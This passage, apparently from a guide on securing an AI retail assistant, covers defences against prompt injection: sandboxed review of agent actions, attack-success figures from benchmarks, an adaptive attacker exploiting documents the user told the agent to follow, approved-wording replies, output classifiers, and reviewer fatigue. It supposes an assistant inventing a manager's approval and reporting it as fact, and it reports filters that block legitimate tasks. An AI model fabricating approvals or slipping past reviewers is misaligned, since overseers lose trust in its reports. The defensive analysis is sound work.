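Hempel and colleagues designed Kairos for such agents. It runs the agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and examines the file changes and network requests that cross the machine's boundary, where tool calls and scripts look the same. Kairos allows an action if the values that control it, such as the recipient of a message, came from trusted sources and the data is allowed to go to its destination. It refuses anything the operator has explicitly forbidden.

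It holds the remaining actions while the agent keeps working on a temporary copy. A person or another model then reviews the changes and decides whether to make them permanent. This gives the reviewer more evidence, because a harmless-looking file may show its purpose only when it runs.

On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of tasks when there was no attack. Refusing every uncertain action instead of reviewing it left the attack rate about the same but cut completed tasks to 42.7%. These are the designers' own results, and because AgentDojo only simulates its tools, they had to replace the real boundary with an adapter.

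The reviewer model can also make mistakes. When an automated attacker rewrote its injections over six rounds, 8.8% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% with no defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the reviewer treated the document's instructions as authorised. *AutoDojo* (2026), which introduced this attacker, found that vague requests are generally riskier. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks on banking tasks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the action open and 13.9% when it was fully specified. The refund function has an advantage here because it leaves nothing to be determined by a document.

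### Rules about what the assistant may say

The retailer also has rules about what the assistant can say. It mustn't promise a refund that the shop won't pay, give legal advice or insult a customer. Code can test whether an order is more than 30 days old, but it can't reliably test whether a sentence amounts to a promise. If the assistant told a customer that she had 90 days, the refund function would stop the payment, but the shop might still have to honour the offer, as Air Canada did.

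For the statements that matter most, the shop can use approved wording. Staff write the reply about refunds, software inserts the number of days from the same setting that the refund function uses, and the model only chooses which reply to send. The restricted answers in FIDES use the same idea. With eight approved replies, a planted review can influence only which of the eight is sent, which is at most three bits of information. It might make the assistant send the exchange rule instead of the refund rule, but it can't add a 90-day period to either.

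Approved wording is less useful for questions that staff didn't expect. If the customer asks whether the coat will fit over a thick jumper, none of the eight replies will help. The assistant then has to write its own answer, which the shop could allow only on subjects where a mistake would do little harm.

Software can also control the format of a free-text answer more easily than its meaning. The shop could display replies as plain text and allow links only from a list of its own pages. Meta recommends something similar for a travel assistant, which should visit only addresses that a trusted source returned, not ones it built itself. Such a list would be safer than a filter that tries to recognise bad links, the kind of protection that failed in EchoLeak.

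An output classifier is a model that reads each reply before the customer sees it and flags those that seem to break a rule. Tallam and Miller propose one to catch instructions copied from documents, suspicious links and replies that contradict the task. They note that existing models exceed 90% accuracy on MNLI, a benchmark that tests whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, but MNLI doesn't measure how well a classifier would recognise an improper promise about a coat. As with claim checkers, false alarms can outnumber correct flags when violations are rare. If one reply in a hundred broke a rule, a classifier that correctly judged 90% of both good and bad replies would raise 11 false alarms for every bad reply it caught.

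Blocking everything a filter flags can stop an application from completing legitimate tasks. When *AutoDojo* added PIGuard, which filters an agent's inputs, to an agent built on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. The attacker that rewrites its injections still succeeded 8.2% of the time. A filter on replies could cause a similar drop if every flag blocked the answer, so the retailer would do better to replace a flagged reply with approved wording or pass the chat to staff. As with a claim checker, the retailer should first test the classifier on replies from its own application.

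### When people approve everything

Meta's rule falls back on human approval when an agent needs all three properties, and CaMeL can ask the user about a doubtful action. Both rely on the person reading the request. Meta cautions that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and Costa and colleagues add that attackers can manipulate the person who approves. Willison points out that careful people are vulnerable too, citing Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Neither Meta nor Willison gives a figure for how often people approve something they shouldn't.

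Routine makes the problem worse. Staff who have to approve every refund may stop reading carefully if only one request in 1,000 is improper. Someone who reads only one in five carefully would catch about a fifth of the improper requests, yet the shop would still record every payment as approved by a person.

Tallam and Miller suggest matching the check to the risk. Reading public information would need only a basic check, changing the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if untrusted text was involved, and irreversible actions would need strict approval. The refund function already works roughly this way, settling ordinary cases by rule and sending only orders above £200 to staff. If those orders make up 5% of refund requests, staff can spend longer on each than if they reviewed every request.

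The reviewer also needs evidence that the assistant didn't write. If the assistant has invented a manager's approval, its summary will probably state the approval as fact. Staff should see the order record, the customer's own message from the log, and the source of anything else that supports the refund. When Hempel and colleagues used a model as the reviewer, they described where each value came from, for example a particular file and not the user's message, because the model treated a label such as "untrusted" as a verdict. Human reviewers may well misread such labels in the same way.

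The shop can measure how often staff wrongly approve refunds by occasionally adding test requests that they should refuse, with payment disabled for those requests. If staff approve 10 out of 50, they are probably also approving about a fifth of the real requests they should refuse, and the shop should send them fewer requests or lower the amount that the assistant can refund.
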